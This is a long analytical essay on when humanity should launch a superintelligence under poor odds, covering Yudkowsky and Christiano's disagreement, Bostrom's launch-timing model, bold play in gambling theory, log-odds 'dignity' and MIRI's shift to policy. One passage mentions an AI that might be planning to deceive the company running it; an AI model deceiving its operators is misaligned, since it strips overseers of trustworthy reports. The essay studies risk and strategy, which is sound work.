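The optimiser's curse applies only to estimates selected for being high. The estimate for a single scheme that nobody picked for its promise is as likely to be too low as too high. A critic who goes through 20 objections to a scheme and keeps the most damaging one will, on average, overrate how damaging it is for the same reason.

Yudkowsky thought that when engineers misjudge a design, it usually does worse than they expected. He wrote in 2022 that when they are badly wrong about a rocket, it usually explodes even earlier than they feared, rather than reaching its target on half the fuel. This is a good argument about any one design, because its many parts all have to work and there are more ways to break it than to improve it by accident.

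The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about the field as a whole. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepted that no current plan was particularly likely to work without a lot of revision, and that people must get the first critical attempt right. But he thought they could learn a great deal from experiments and failures before that attempt, so a current plan's chance of success is a poor guide to the chances of the plan they eventually carry out. He did not believe that surviving worlds have the kind of plan Yudkowsky was looking for.

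Christiano also pointed out that hopes can be alternatives. If ten approaches each have an independent 4% chance of solving the problem, the chance that at least one does is about 34%. This helps only if researchers can recognise the successful approach before anyone launches, and if the approaches don't all fail for the same reason. Yudkowsky's picture of a single small target suggests that they would all fail together.

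Christiano argued that Yudkowsky was confident the problem is very hard largely because he had worked on it without success. But society as a whole had made very little effort so far, and Christiano thought Yudkowsky's institute would also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. He accused Yudkowsky of moving from "this cannot be solved easily" to "this cannot be solved". A reader who had privately made a similar list saw the same shift, from saying that an approach does not obviously work to saying that it is doomed. Christiano thought that people mostly do not know how hard the problem is, and that it may well be very hard.

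So Nesov's demand for knowledge applies to pessimists too. The method that Ord and colleagues used for very small risks shows how much certainty a claim of zero requires. Suppose that Yudkowsky is 90% sure of his argument that a scheme cannot work, and that the scheme would have its apparent 40% chance if he were wrong. Its overall chance is then

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 40% = 4%,

which is forty times the baseline chance in Nesov's example. To bring it down to that baseline of 0.1%, he would have to be 99.75% sure. He could reply that a scheme which survives one objection will run into another, so that even if he were wrong its chance would be far below 40%. If it were 1%, being 90% sure would be enough. The disagreement then returns to how small the target is.

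Christiano argued that if two decades of thinking about AI had given Yudkowsky reliable intuitions, he should be able to make better predictions than people who do not share them. Christiano offered to make competing forecasts on any questions Yudkowsky thought would provide evidence. The same test would work for optimists. Researchers could write down a probability of success for each safety technique before they try it on existing systems, then count how often the techniques they rated at 40% succeed. If about 40% do, their guesses deserve some weight, and if almost none do, Yudkowsky was right about the optimists. This record would still come from systems that people can switch off and repair, so its value for the first launch that they cannot undo would depend on how similar the two situations are.

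## When a plan with poor odds should be launched

After estimating a plan's odds, people still have to decide whether to carry it out. The calculation is simple if success and doom are the only possible outcomes.

### The plan with the best chance

Let U(success) and U(doom) be the values of the two outcomes, and let *p* be a plan's chance of success. The plan's expected utility is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

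*p*U(success) + (1 − *p*)U(doom) = U(doom) + *p*[U(success) − U(doom)].

U(doom) and the difference in square brackets are the same for every plan, and the difference is positive because success is better than doom. Plans therefore differ only in *p*, and the one with the highest *p* has the highest expected utility.

Higher stakes do not change how plans rank. If success became a trillion times more valuable, the gap between two plans would grow, but the better plan would still be better. Risk aversion does not change the ranking either. It may lower the value a person puts on a wonderful future, but it lowers U(success) equally for every plan. The stakes do matter when people decide how much money or comfort to give up for a higher *p*.

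Holding back is also a plan, and its chance of success is the baseline chance, *b*. Builders should therefore launch if *p* is greater than *b*. In Nesov's example, *p* is 1% and *b* is 0.1%, so they should launch. In his opposite case, where doing nothing leads to a good outcome, *b* is close to 100% and no launch can improve on it.

When both numbers are small, a small error in either can change whether the plan should be launched. If *b* is really 2%, launching the same 1% plan halves humanity's chance of success. Most people would call both a 98% and a 99.9% chance of doom "almost certain", but builders should launch only in the second case.

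Builders who are unsure of *b* should use its average. Suppose they are 95% confident that *b* is 0.1%, but see a 5% chance that they have overlooked some way out, such as a treaty that holds, which would make *b* 20%. The average is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%,

so they should hold back, even though they are 95% confident that launching would multiply humanity's chances by ten.

People who want to launch also have a motive to underestimate *b*. Carl Shulman, another commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, granted that a more reckless rival can justify cutting back on precautions, but he warned that the argument goes wrong when people use it in a biased way.

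### How long to wait

The baseline chance includes the possibility that the same builders come back later with a better plan. The blogger Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, raised this issue when he asked how much research is enough. He assumed that a machine built immediately by people who had thought about safety would already be more likely to be Friendly than a careless competitor's. On that assumption, they should continue their research as long as they could still be sure of finishing first.

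Builders usually can't tell when that moment is. Let *h* be the chance that somebody else launches within the next year, and *r* the chance that this other launch succeeds. If the builders wait a year, there is a 1 − *h* chance that they can still launch their improved plan, which succeeds with probability *p*<sub>next</sub>. Waiting a year is better than launching now if

(1 − *h*)*p*<sub>next</sub> + *hr* > *p*<sub>now</sub>.

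Suppose *h* is 10% and *r* is zero. If a year of research would raise the plan's chance of success from 1% to 2%, waiting gives a chance of 0.9 × 2% = 1.8%, so the builders should wait. If the research would achieve nothing, waiting gives 0.9%, so they should launch now. The two options are equal if the research would raise the plan's chance to about 1.11%.

The rival's chance of success matters as much as its speed. If a rival's launch would be as likely to succeed as the builders' own launch today, *r* equals *p*<sub>now</sub>, and any improvement in the builders' odds is worth waiting for. To justify hurrying, the builders have to believe that the rival is close behind and that its launch would be less likely to succeed than their own.

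The next table shows a plan whose chance of success starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point a year, assuming that any rival's launch is certain to fail.

| Years of waiting | Plan's chance by then | Overall chance if *h* is 10% | Overall chance if *h* is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.35% | 1.05% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 4.5% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
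| 10 | 6.0% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 8.5% | 1.8% | 0.04% |

With a 10% yearly risk, the builders do best to wait seven or eight years. This more than doubles humanity's chance of success, even though a rival is more likely than not to launch first. With a 30% risk, they should wait only one year. The calculation keeps the yearly risk *h* fixed, although real rivals may speed up or slow down in response.

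Looking only one year ahead can also mislead. Suppose research will achieve nothing this year but will raise the plan's chance to 5% the year after. With *h* at 10%, launching now is better than waiting one year, but waiting two years gives a chance of success of 0.81 × 5%, or about 4%. The builders need to compare launching now with the best later date.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, studied a similar choice in which delay carries a constant yearly risk of catastrophe from other causes. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the level of that risk. For example, if the risk of a failed launch falls by a tenth each year and the risk from other causes is 0.3% a year, people should launch once the risk of failure is down to about 3%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could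 be a rational gamble for humanity. He also noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks.

### What growth and longer lives could justify

The launch condition is only about whether humanity gets a good future. Economists have asked instead how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for higher incomes and longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones imagined a planner who tries to maximise total welfare by choosing how long to run an AI that speeds up growth. Each year of running it carries the same risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, and the tolerable risk is much greater if AI also reduces mortality.

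A simplified model of this kind helps explain both results. In it, AI raises incomes by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Welfare today is 6, on a scale where a 1% rise in today's income adds about 0.01. The planner cares only about the level of welfare people have when the AI stops.

In the first case, every 10% rise in income adds about 0.1 to welfare, however rich people already are. Each extra year of AI therefore adds 0.1, but its risk brings an expected loss of 1% of the welfare at stake. That loss is 0.06 at first, grows as people have more to lose, and reaches 0.1 when welfare is 10. The planner therefore runs the AI for 40 years. If humanity survives, people will be about 55 times richer, but there is a 33% chance that it will not.

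Suppose now that extra income loses its value faster, so that welfare is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is income compared with today's. Welfare is still 6 today, but no amount of money can raise it above 7. The planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is about 4%. Even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off risk of no more than one in seven.

Gains from longer lives reach this limit more slowly. If AI doubled people's remaining years at today's income, the gain would justify a one-off risk of up to 50% in both versions of the model.

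### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine improves dramatically. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Success therefore has a narrower meaning in his model. It is a launch that lets people now alive stay young and healthy and live much longer.

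The average person has about 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a yearly risk of death of about 0.07%, and if everybody could keep that risk permanently, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that a launch kills everyone at once, launching now gives a longer expected life than never launching if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

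or if *x* is below about 97%. The limit rises to 99.7% if life after the launch is ten times as good as life now. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, with no gain in quality, the limit falls to 33%.

Nesov's 1% plan fails the simplest version of this test because people would give up 40 years for a 1% chance of 1,400 years, which is worth only 14. The plan passes if they would otherwise face almost certain doom, as in his example, because they would then have far fewer than 40 years to lose.

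The 97% also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. With Bostrom's medium discount rate, under which people value each year 3% less than the one before, his formula gives a limit of about 44%.

He then lets people delay the launch while researchers reduce the risk. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate now, 1/40, and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. If research reduces the launch risk at a continuous rate *s*, people maximise their expected years of life by launching once the risk has fallen to

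(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *s*).

Each person's chance of dying in the next year, about 2.5%, now has much the same effect as the risk that a rival launches first. The table gives the resulting delays, without discounting.

| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Delay if the risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
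| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A short delay removes most of the danger when research progresses quickly, but when it barely progresses, people die during the wait for little gain in safety. The longest delays make sense when progress is between these extremes and the starting risk is high.

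In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research progresses fastest just after an AGI exists, because researchers can then study the actual system. He supposes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, at 25% for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause at that stage usually lasts between a few months and a few years. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people who could control the whole schedule would often do better to reach AGI sooner and then pause.

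He also lets people test the system during the pause and decide when to launch based on the results. Testing can lower or raise the average risk at launch. In one scenario, it lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the risk from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off on average in both cases, because they can launch early after good results and keep working after bad ones.

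Bostrom does not present these figures as a policy. Nobody controls the date of a launch, and he lists many ways a pause could do harm, such as moving the work into secret military projects or becoming permanent. He is more favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

### Replies about future generations

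In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that the calculation leaves out things that ordinary people want, such as happy lives for their children and for the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He agreed that the wish for the world to continue needed a separate analysis, which he had put off. He claimed only that the person-affecting view may be one part of a better view, not that it is correct on its own.

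Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that if they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago. This slightly overstates the problem, because in the basic model a gamble needs about a 3% chance of success to be worthwhile. But if the prize were 14,000 years instead of 1,400, a 0.3% chance would be enough, and a large enough prize would justify almost any gamble.

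The two then disagreed about how much people care about future generations. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. The commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. A third participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked directly did not consider human extinction uniquely bad.

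How much this matters can be worked out by adding a term to Bostrom's inequality. Let *F* be the value that the average living person puts on future generations, measured in years of that person's own life. Assume for the moment that humanity's future is secure if nobody launches. Launching is then better if

(1 − *x*)(1,400 + *F*) > 40 + *F*, or *x* < 1,360 / (1,400 + *F*).

| Value placed on future generations | Highest acceptable risk |
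|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% |
| 40 years, as much as the rest of one's own life | 94% |
| 1,400 years | 49% |
| 14,000 years | 9% |
| 140,000 years | 1% |

Moderate concern for future generations hardly changes the result, because the possible gain of 1,400 years of life is so large. It matters more if people discount later years by 3%. With that discount, someone who values future generations as much as the rest of their own life should accept a risk of up to 28%, compared with 44% for someone who does not care about them.

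People who care about future generations above everything else would leave the years that living people gain or lose out of the comparison. If they also accept that humanity might not survive without superintelligence, they should launch when 1 − *x* is greater than humanity's chance of surviving without it. This is the same launch condition as before, as long as the good futures are about equally good. Bostrom notes that on this impersonal view even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk, as he argued in 2003.

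### Replies about consent

A patient decides whether to have surgery, but a launch would expose everyone to the risk, including people who had refused it. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticised Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Häggström thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he considers somewhat excessive, but he thinks builders should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

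He also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He expects that the average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. He cites no survey, so this is a guess. If he is right, ordinary caution about one's own life cannot explain the reaction. Studies in health economics find that people value extra years less as their lives get longer, but a typical estimate of this effect would lower Bostrom's 97% only to about 93%. People who refuse a 1% risk must either doubt that they would live to 1,000 or care about something other than their own years.

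Kulveit made a related complaint, that the analysis lets a social planner decide when the patient has surgery. Bostrom replied that people can study how a choice would affect various interests without settling who should make it, just as a patient who has the final say may still want to know the odds. This answers the charge that the calculation is illegitimate, but it doesn't address Häggström's worry that people who are able to launch will act on the calculation without asking anyone.

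Bostrom's model shows why agreement would be difficult. Suppose the risk of a launch is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. By his formula, a person with ten years left to live does best if the launch happens in about four months, when the risk is still 48%. A person with 60 years left does best to wait almost 13 years, until the risk has fallen to 13%. A majority vote would settle the date, but the people who lost the vote would face the same risk as everyone else.

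## Long shots or small improvements when the odds are bad

People without a promising plan must decide what to work on, not just whether and when to launch. They can put everything into one long shot, or collect small improvements and hope that enough of them add up. A simple version of this choice has an exact solution in gambling theory, which is to take the long shot when the odds are bad. In April 2022 Yudkowsky gave nearly the opposite advice about AI.

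### When a gambler should bet everything

Shepp (2009) describes a gambler whom the mafia will kill unless he repays his whole debt. He has less than he owes, but he can bet at a casino. Repaying part of the debt would not help, so he wants the highest chance of reaching the full amount.

In 1965 the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that a gambler trying to reach a target through unfavourable bets can't do better than "bold play". At each bet he stakes everything he has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. If his target is 40 units, he stakes 10 when he has 10, and also when he has 30, because winning more would be useless.

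An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, of which 18 are red, and a bet on red pays even money. Suppose the gambler has 20 units and needs 40. If he stakes all 20 at once, he succeeds 47.4% of the time. If he bets one unit at a time until he has either 40 or nothing, his chance is

1 / [1 + (*q*/*w*)<sup>20</sup>],

where *w* is the chance of winning a bet and *q* the chance of losing it. This comes to about 11%. The casino keeps on average one nineteenth of every unit he stakes. With the single bet he stakes 20 units and loses about one on average. With unit bets he stakes about 298 units in total before the game ends, and loses nearly 16 of his original 20 on average.

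The ranking reverses if the bets favour the gambler.

| Chance of winning each bet | Success with one bet of 20 | Success with bets of one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 1.8% |
| 47.4% (roulette) | 47.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 98% |

*Discrete Red-and-Black with Fortune-Dependent Win Probabilities* (Dubins, 1998) showed that small bets remain optimal even when the chance of winning changes with the gambler's fortune, as long as that chance never falls below one half.

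Shepp notes that bold play is not always the only optimal strategy in an unfavourable game. A gambler with 25 units who needs 40 has a 59% chance if he plays boldly and stakes 15. He has the same chance if he starts with a cautious stake of 5 and then plays boldly with the 20 or 30 units he has left.

### Where AI plans differ from roulette

The theorem assumes that only reaching the target matters, which fits the view that safety is pass-fail. It also assumes independent, identical bets with two outcomes each, as Virtual Laboratories' *Red and Black* sets out. The gambler knows the odds, can stake any amount he has, and can play for as long as he likes.

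According to *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems* (2016), bold play is still optimal with a limited number of bets if each bet has at most an even chance of winning and pays no more than even money.

Chen (2012) reports that when the target keeps moving away, like a debt that grows with inflation, bold play remains optimal for even-money bets but not always for bets at other odds. The exception is surprising, because a receding target ought to make boldness more attractive. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* found that when stakes are limited, bold play remains optimal if the limit is the target divided by a whole number, such as 10 units for a target of 40, but not necessarily for other limits.

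*Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* describes an equilibrium between two gamblers in which the disadvantaged player bets boldly and the favoured one timidly. The case for boldness at a disadvantage is therefore fairly robust, as long as the game really is unfavourable.

It is doubtful whether this applies to AI. A year of safety research takes money and time, but if it finds nothing, people are usually not much worse off, and if it succeeds, everyone can use the result. Many such steps resemble the 55% bets in the table, where many small bets work better than one large one. Someone who thinks that rivals gain more each year than safety research does will see the same year as an unfavorable bet, like a spin of the roulette wheel, so two people can accept the theorem and still give opposite advice.

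Unlike a roulette player, who learns nothing about the wheel by betting, researchers can also learn which approaches are hopeless before they commit to one. The gambler loses only his own money, but a bold AI plan that fails may use up time and public trust that other people's plans needed.

### Counting progress in log odds

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI had adopted a "Death With Dignity" strategy. A colleague at MIRI explained that the pessimism was serious, though the title was a joke. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not work out how to make a superintelligence safe. Since survival looked unattainable, he suggested that people aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

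He measured dignity in log odds of survival, so a project that doubles humanity's chance "from 0% to 0%" earns one bit of dignity. His colleague took each 0% to mean a chance too low to estimate well, which could improve greatly without reaching 10%.

The measure comes from the "logistic success curve", which Yudkowsky had described in a 2017 dialogue about computer security. If *L* is the log odds in bits, the chance of success is

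*p* = 2<sup>*L*</sup> / (1 + 2<sup>*L*</sup>).

The chance of success plotted against *L* is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. One bit always doubles the odds, but how much it raises the chance of success depends on the starting odds.

| Chance of success now | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points | Bits needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 | 13.3 |
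| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | None |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | None |

Doubling the odds of success, a gain of one bit, raises the probability about 1,700 times as much at 50% as at 0.01%. Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to his own effort. He had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought humanity's chance of survival was around 50%. Once he thought it was close to zero, he allowed himself to work a little less.

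The small improvements he had in mind were often indirect. For example, he thought it more dignified if researchers warned a company that its AI might be planning to deceive it, even if the managers then went ahead. One reader took his advice to be Bostrom's maxipok, the rule to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, with added warnings about plans that only look hopeful. That reader's example of a useful small step was electing a president who understood the problem, which would not solve it but would make a later warning from scientists more likely to succeed.

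### Why people who disagree can use the same unit

Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked its use of log odds to measure progress. He imagined a major research breakthrough in a world where he put the risk of doom at 20% and Yudkowsky put it at 99%. Christiano's estimate might fall by ten percentage points, to 10%, and Yudkowsky's by one, to 98%. In log odds, that is a gain of 1.2 bits for Christiano and 1.0 for Yudkowsky, so they nearly agree about how much the breakthrough helped.

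Another commenter compared the problem to opening a combination lock in the dark, without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 provides 3.3 bits of information whether there are three dials or ten. So people can agree on how much progress this is even if they disagree about how much work remains.

The lock closely resembles Nesov's cryptographic key. Nesov dismissed ten bits found late as worthless, but they would earn ten bits of dignity on Yudkowsky's scale. Both judgments can be right, because the value of those bits depends on whether anyone has time to find the rest.

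A third commenter gave a reason why equal pieces of work might earn equal numbers of bits. Suppose that safety research has to reach some quality *T* to succeed. Its expected quality is *m*, and luck adds an error that follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat thicker tails than the normal one. If the spread of the error is *s*, the natural log odds of success are

(*m* − *T*) / *s*.

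Raising *m* by one unit adds 1/*s* to the log odds, whatever *T* is. An optimist who thinks *T* is low and a pessimist who thinks it is high will therefore credit the work with the same gain in log odds.

This depends on the shape of the curve. If luck follows a normal distribution, moving from four standard deviations below the threshold to three adds 5.4 bits, while moving from one below to the threshold adds only 2.4. The pessimist should then give the same work more credit than the optimist does. Measuring progress in bits makes judgements easier to compare, but people who disagree about the danger may still disagree about the progress.

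MIRI's researchers could have used a common unit for measuring improvements, because their estimates of the risk differed widely. The colleague who explained Yudkowsky's joke had surveyed them about a year earlier, and the five who replied put the risk at between 66% and 98%. One more bit, which doubles the odds of success, would raise the most optimistic respondent's chance of success from 34% to 51% and the most pessimistic one's from 2% to 4%.

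### The objection from a lottery

If each plan has a single overall chance of success, log odds and probabilities rank the plans in the same order. The rankings can differ when people average log odds over several possibilities. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed this with a lottery that leaves humanity with either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, each equally likely.

The overall chance is

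0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 1% = 0.55%,

which is better than a flat 0.5%. Out of 10,000 worlds, 55 would survive with the lottery and 50 without it.

In bits, the log odds of 0.1% are −9.96 and of 1% are −6.63. Their average is −8.30, which corresponds to a chance of 0.32%. The flat 0.5% has log odds of −7.64, so someone who maximises average log odds will choose it and give up five worlds in every 10,000.

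The verdict also depends on when people learn which case they are in. If they never learn, the lottery is a 0.55% chance, with log odds of −7.50, and it beats the flat chance. If they learn first, they average the log odds of the two cases and get −8.30. The information seems to lower the score by 0.8 bits, although it does not reduce anyone's chance of survival. The commenter warned that a person who followed the rule literally might avoid finding out how bad the situation was. This would be an odd result for Yudkowsky, who wanted people to keep facing reality.

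The rule therefore conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice under risk, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Under that theory, two lotteries with the same final chances are equally good, regardless of the order in which people learn the results. The rule avoids worthwhile gambles when the chance of success is below 50% and accepts poor ones when it is above 50%. For example, an even lottery between a 99% and a 99.9% chance of success gives 99.45% overall, but its average log odds are higher than those of a fixed 99.5% chance, so the rule ranks it higher.

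### Betting a fraction of the bankroll

Yudkowsky answered that log odds were a guide for the short term, but that over the long term people should maximise the probability itself. He compared this to a gambler who has a 51% chance of doubling his bankroll and a 49% chance of losing it. The bet is favourable on average, but a gambler who expects many more opportunities should not stake everything on it. If he did so ten times in a row, he would have a 99.9% chance of being ruined. To grow his money as fast as possible in the long run, he should stake 2% of it each time, which maximises the average logarithm of his bankroll.

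Yudkowsky thought log odds worked the same way if people could expect more opportunities to improve them gradually, and did not expect any opportunity to gain much probability at once. He would drop the rule once humanity's chance had risen out of the flat part of the curve.

An invented example shows how much depends on the number of opportunities. Suppose humanity would have a 0.1% chance of success without further work. At each opportunity, people choose between a steady project that multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a risky project that is equally likely to multiply them by four or divide them by four. The steady project adds about 0.58 bits to the log odds, and the risky one adds nothing on average.

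| Number of opportunities | Chance of success with steady projects | Chance of success with risky projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| 15 | 30% | 11% |
| 20 | 77% | 14% |

Risky projects are better when there are few opportunities, because steady work can't raise the chance of success much and a failed gamble loses almost nothing when that chance is already tiny. The gambler at the roulette table is in the same position. With 15 or more opportunities, steady work alone can reach the steep part of the curve, and the log-odds rule is right.

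Yudkowsky expected people to find only a handful of projects worth a few bits before everybody died. His comparison with a bankroll is weakest if that forecast is right, because it makes more sense to take risks when there are few opportunities. His preference for steady projects would then depend on his separate claim that risky schemes are much worse than they look.

The commenter also objected that anyone who expects a series of improvements should include them in today's estimate. In the example, people who know they will complete 20 steady projects should already put humanity's chance at 77%, because 0.1% is only the chance if everyone stops working. Log odds can still help in choosing the next project, but only as a rule of thumb, like the points a learning program gets for clearing levels when the real aim is to finish the game.

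### Assuming the luck one needs

People with poor odds often reason that they may as well assume their scheme will work, since everyone will die if it doesn't. This argument is valid in one case. Let A be the assumption that the scheme needs. The chance of success after any action is

P(success) = P(A) × P(success | A) + P(not A) × P(success | not A).

If success is impossible whenever A is false, the second term is zero for every action. People should then choose the action that works best if A is true, however unlikely A is.

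The argument fails if another action could succeed even if A is false. Suppose A has a 10% chance of being true. A bold scheme has a 5% chance of success if A is true and none otherwise, so its overall chance is 0.5%. General preparation, such as training researchers and improving relations between laboratories, has a 1% chance whether or not A is true. Someone who assumes A compares 5% with 1% and picks the scheme, although preparation is twice as likely to succeed.

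Yudkowsky's main practical complaint was that people don't stop at one assumption. They meet another unpleasant fact, decide that they are doomed if it is true, and assume that it is false as well. After three independent assumptions that each have a 10% chance, they are planning for a world with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

Even a scheme that was certain to work in that world would have only a 0.1% chance overall, a tenth of the chance with general preparation. The loss is smaller if the assumptions tend to be true together. If the second and third each have a 50% chance once the ones before them are true, the chance that all three are true is 2.5%. But Yudkowsky thought that people who reason this way usually don't count their assumptions. He wrote that if there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it exactly once.

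He also expected survivors to behave differently. He thought unforeseen good luck was much more likely than the specific luck a particular scheme needs, and that it would benefit people who had kept an accurate picture of the world and had the skills and resources to respond. Desperate schemes would drain those resources, and he thought most would do harm. He also applied his usual heavy discount for optimistic estimates.

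### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted the goal of maximising log odds but found Yudkowsky's slogan depressing. When he searched for "dying with dignity" online, the first results were about terminally ill patients who chose to end their lives. He preferred "play to your outs", an expression from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind has to work out which cards, called "outs", could still win the game and prepare for one of them to turn up, even if this is unlikely, because losing more slowly gains nothing.

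Ladish warned against relying on any particular clever scheme, although playing to one's outs can sound like assuming the luck one needs. He thought that playing to one's outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them, whether through new safety methods, talented researchers, or policies that would give people more time. If people have no out, they should look for one instead of settling for the nearest substitute.

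He did think it legitimate to work on something that must succeed for humanity to survive, even if the other necessary parts of the plan will probably fail. The arithmetic supports this view. Suppose survival requires three independent things, each with a 10% chance, so that the overall chance is 0.1%. If someone's work raises one of these chances to 20%, the overall chance doubles to 0.2%. It would also double if the other two things were certain, so a researcher can ignore them when judging how many bits the work will add. But ignoring them is dangerous when people are deciding whether to launch. If they treat the other two as certain, they will think they have a 20% chance when they have 0.2%, and may give up a better baseline chance.

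Several readers of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* thought the card-game analogy was misleading, because players of *Magic* or poker can often list all their outs, the cards that would save them, but nobody knows all of humanity's. A person who plays to the few outs they can think of may ruin other outs without noticing. One reader added that if an out is that the next few turns may go better than expected, ordinary good play is usually better than a gamble. Another imagined a hundred people following the slogan separately and getting in each other's way.

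Ladish replied that too few people were trying to make good plans, and that this was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. A leading safety researcher had told him the day before that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had hurt their motivation. A critic answered that a plan that does great damage is much easier to find than one that solves the problem, so the slogan could do net harm even if it misled only a few readers. Ladish conceded that the concern was legitimate. He took some comfort in how people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995.

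Neither side had data on how the slogans affected people. A reader who defended "dignity" thought the word useful because people can often sense which of two plans is more dignified even when both seem to have no chance. Someone who doubts that this sense tracks the real odds has little reason to use the word.

### What MIRI did next

MIRI had already admitted in December 2020 that the research effort it began in 2017 had largely failed. In 2023, after Yudkowsky's post, its leaders moved most of their effort from research to persuading governments and the public, rather than picking a single bold technical scheme or giving up.

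Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). MIRI still thought it very unlikely that safety research would progress fast enough to prevent extinction. But the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers and the public much more willing to discuss the danger, and MIRI now saw "a glimmer of hope" in regulation. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood such systems far better and could keep them out of careless or malicious hands. MIRI would use its communications work to support this aim and continue its research at a lower priority. It later set up a group to study the technical side of such agreements.

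In Yudkowsky's terms, MIRI was responding to unexpected good luck. It was also playing to a distant out. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a longtime leader of MIRI, hoped that people would use the halt to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by copying minds into computers, so that smarter people could solve the safety problem. The plan requires governments to agree, the agreement to last, and the enhancement to work. One reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* thought that mind uploading was many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI was probably only a few years off.

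Another reader expected MIRI to gain little political influence while discouraging people from doing technical research. If that is right, the campaign could lower humanity's chances. If it is wrong, a failed campaign would leave the world roughly where it was, whereas a failed launch would kill everyone. Builders must therefore show that a launch beats the baseline chance before they attempt it, but MIRI can pursue its long shot without showing this first. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt in a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025.

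## Unequal outcomes and very small chances

The worldwide halt that MIRI wants would need governments strong enough to enforce it for many years. Such governments might prevent extinction and still leave people with a worse future than they could otherwise have had. Comparing plans only by their chance of success leaves out this harm, because it treats all successes as equally good and all failures as equally bad.

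### Maxipok

Bostrom gave the best-known argument for concentrating on the chance of success. In 2003 he pointed out that galaxies last for billions of years, while people can speed up or delay the settlement of space by a few decades at most. If the future could last a billion years, a utilitarian should accept a delay of ten million years, or 1% of that time, to raise the probability of reaching it by one percentage point. This calculation counts everyone who might ever live, whereas his 2026 model of when to launch counts only people who are already alive.

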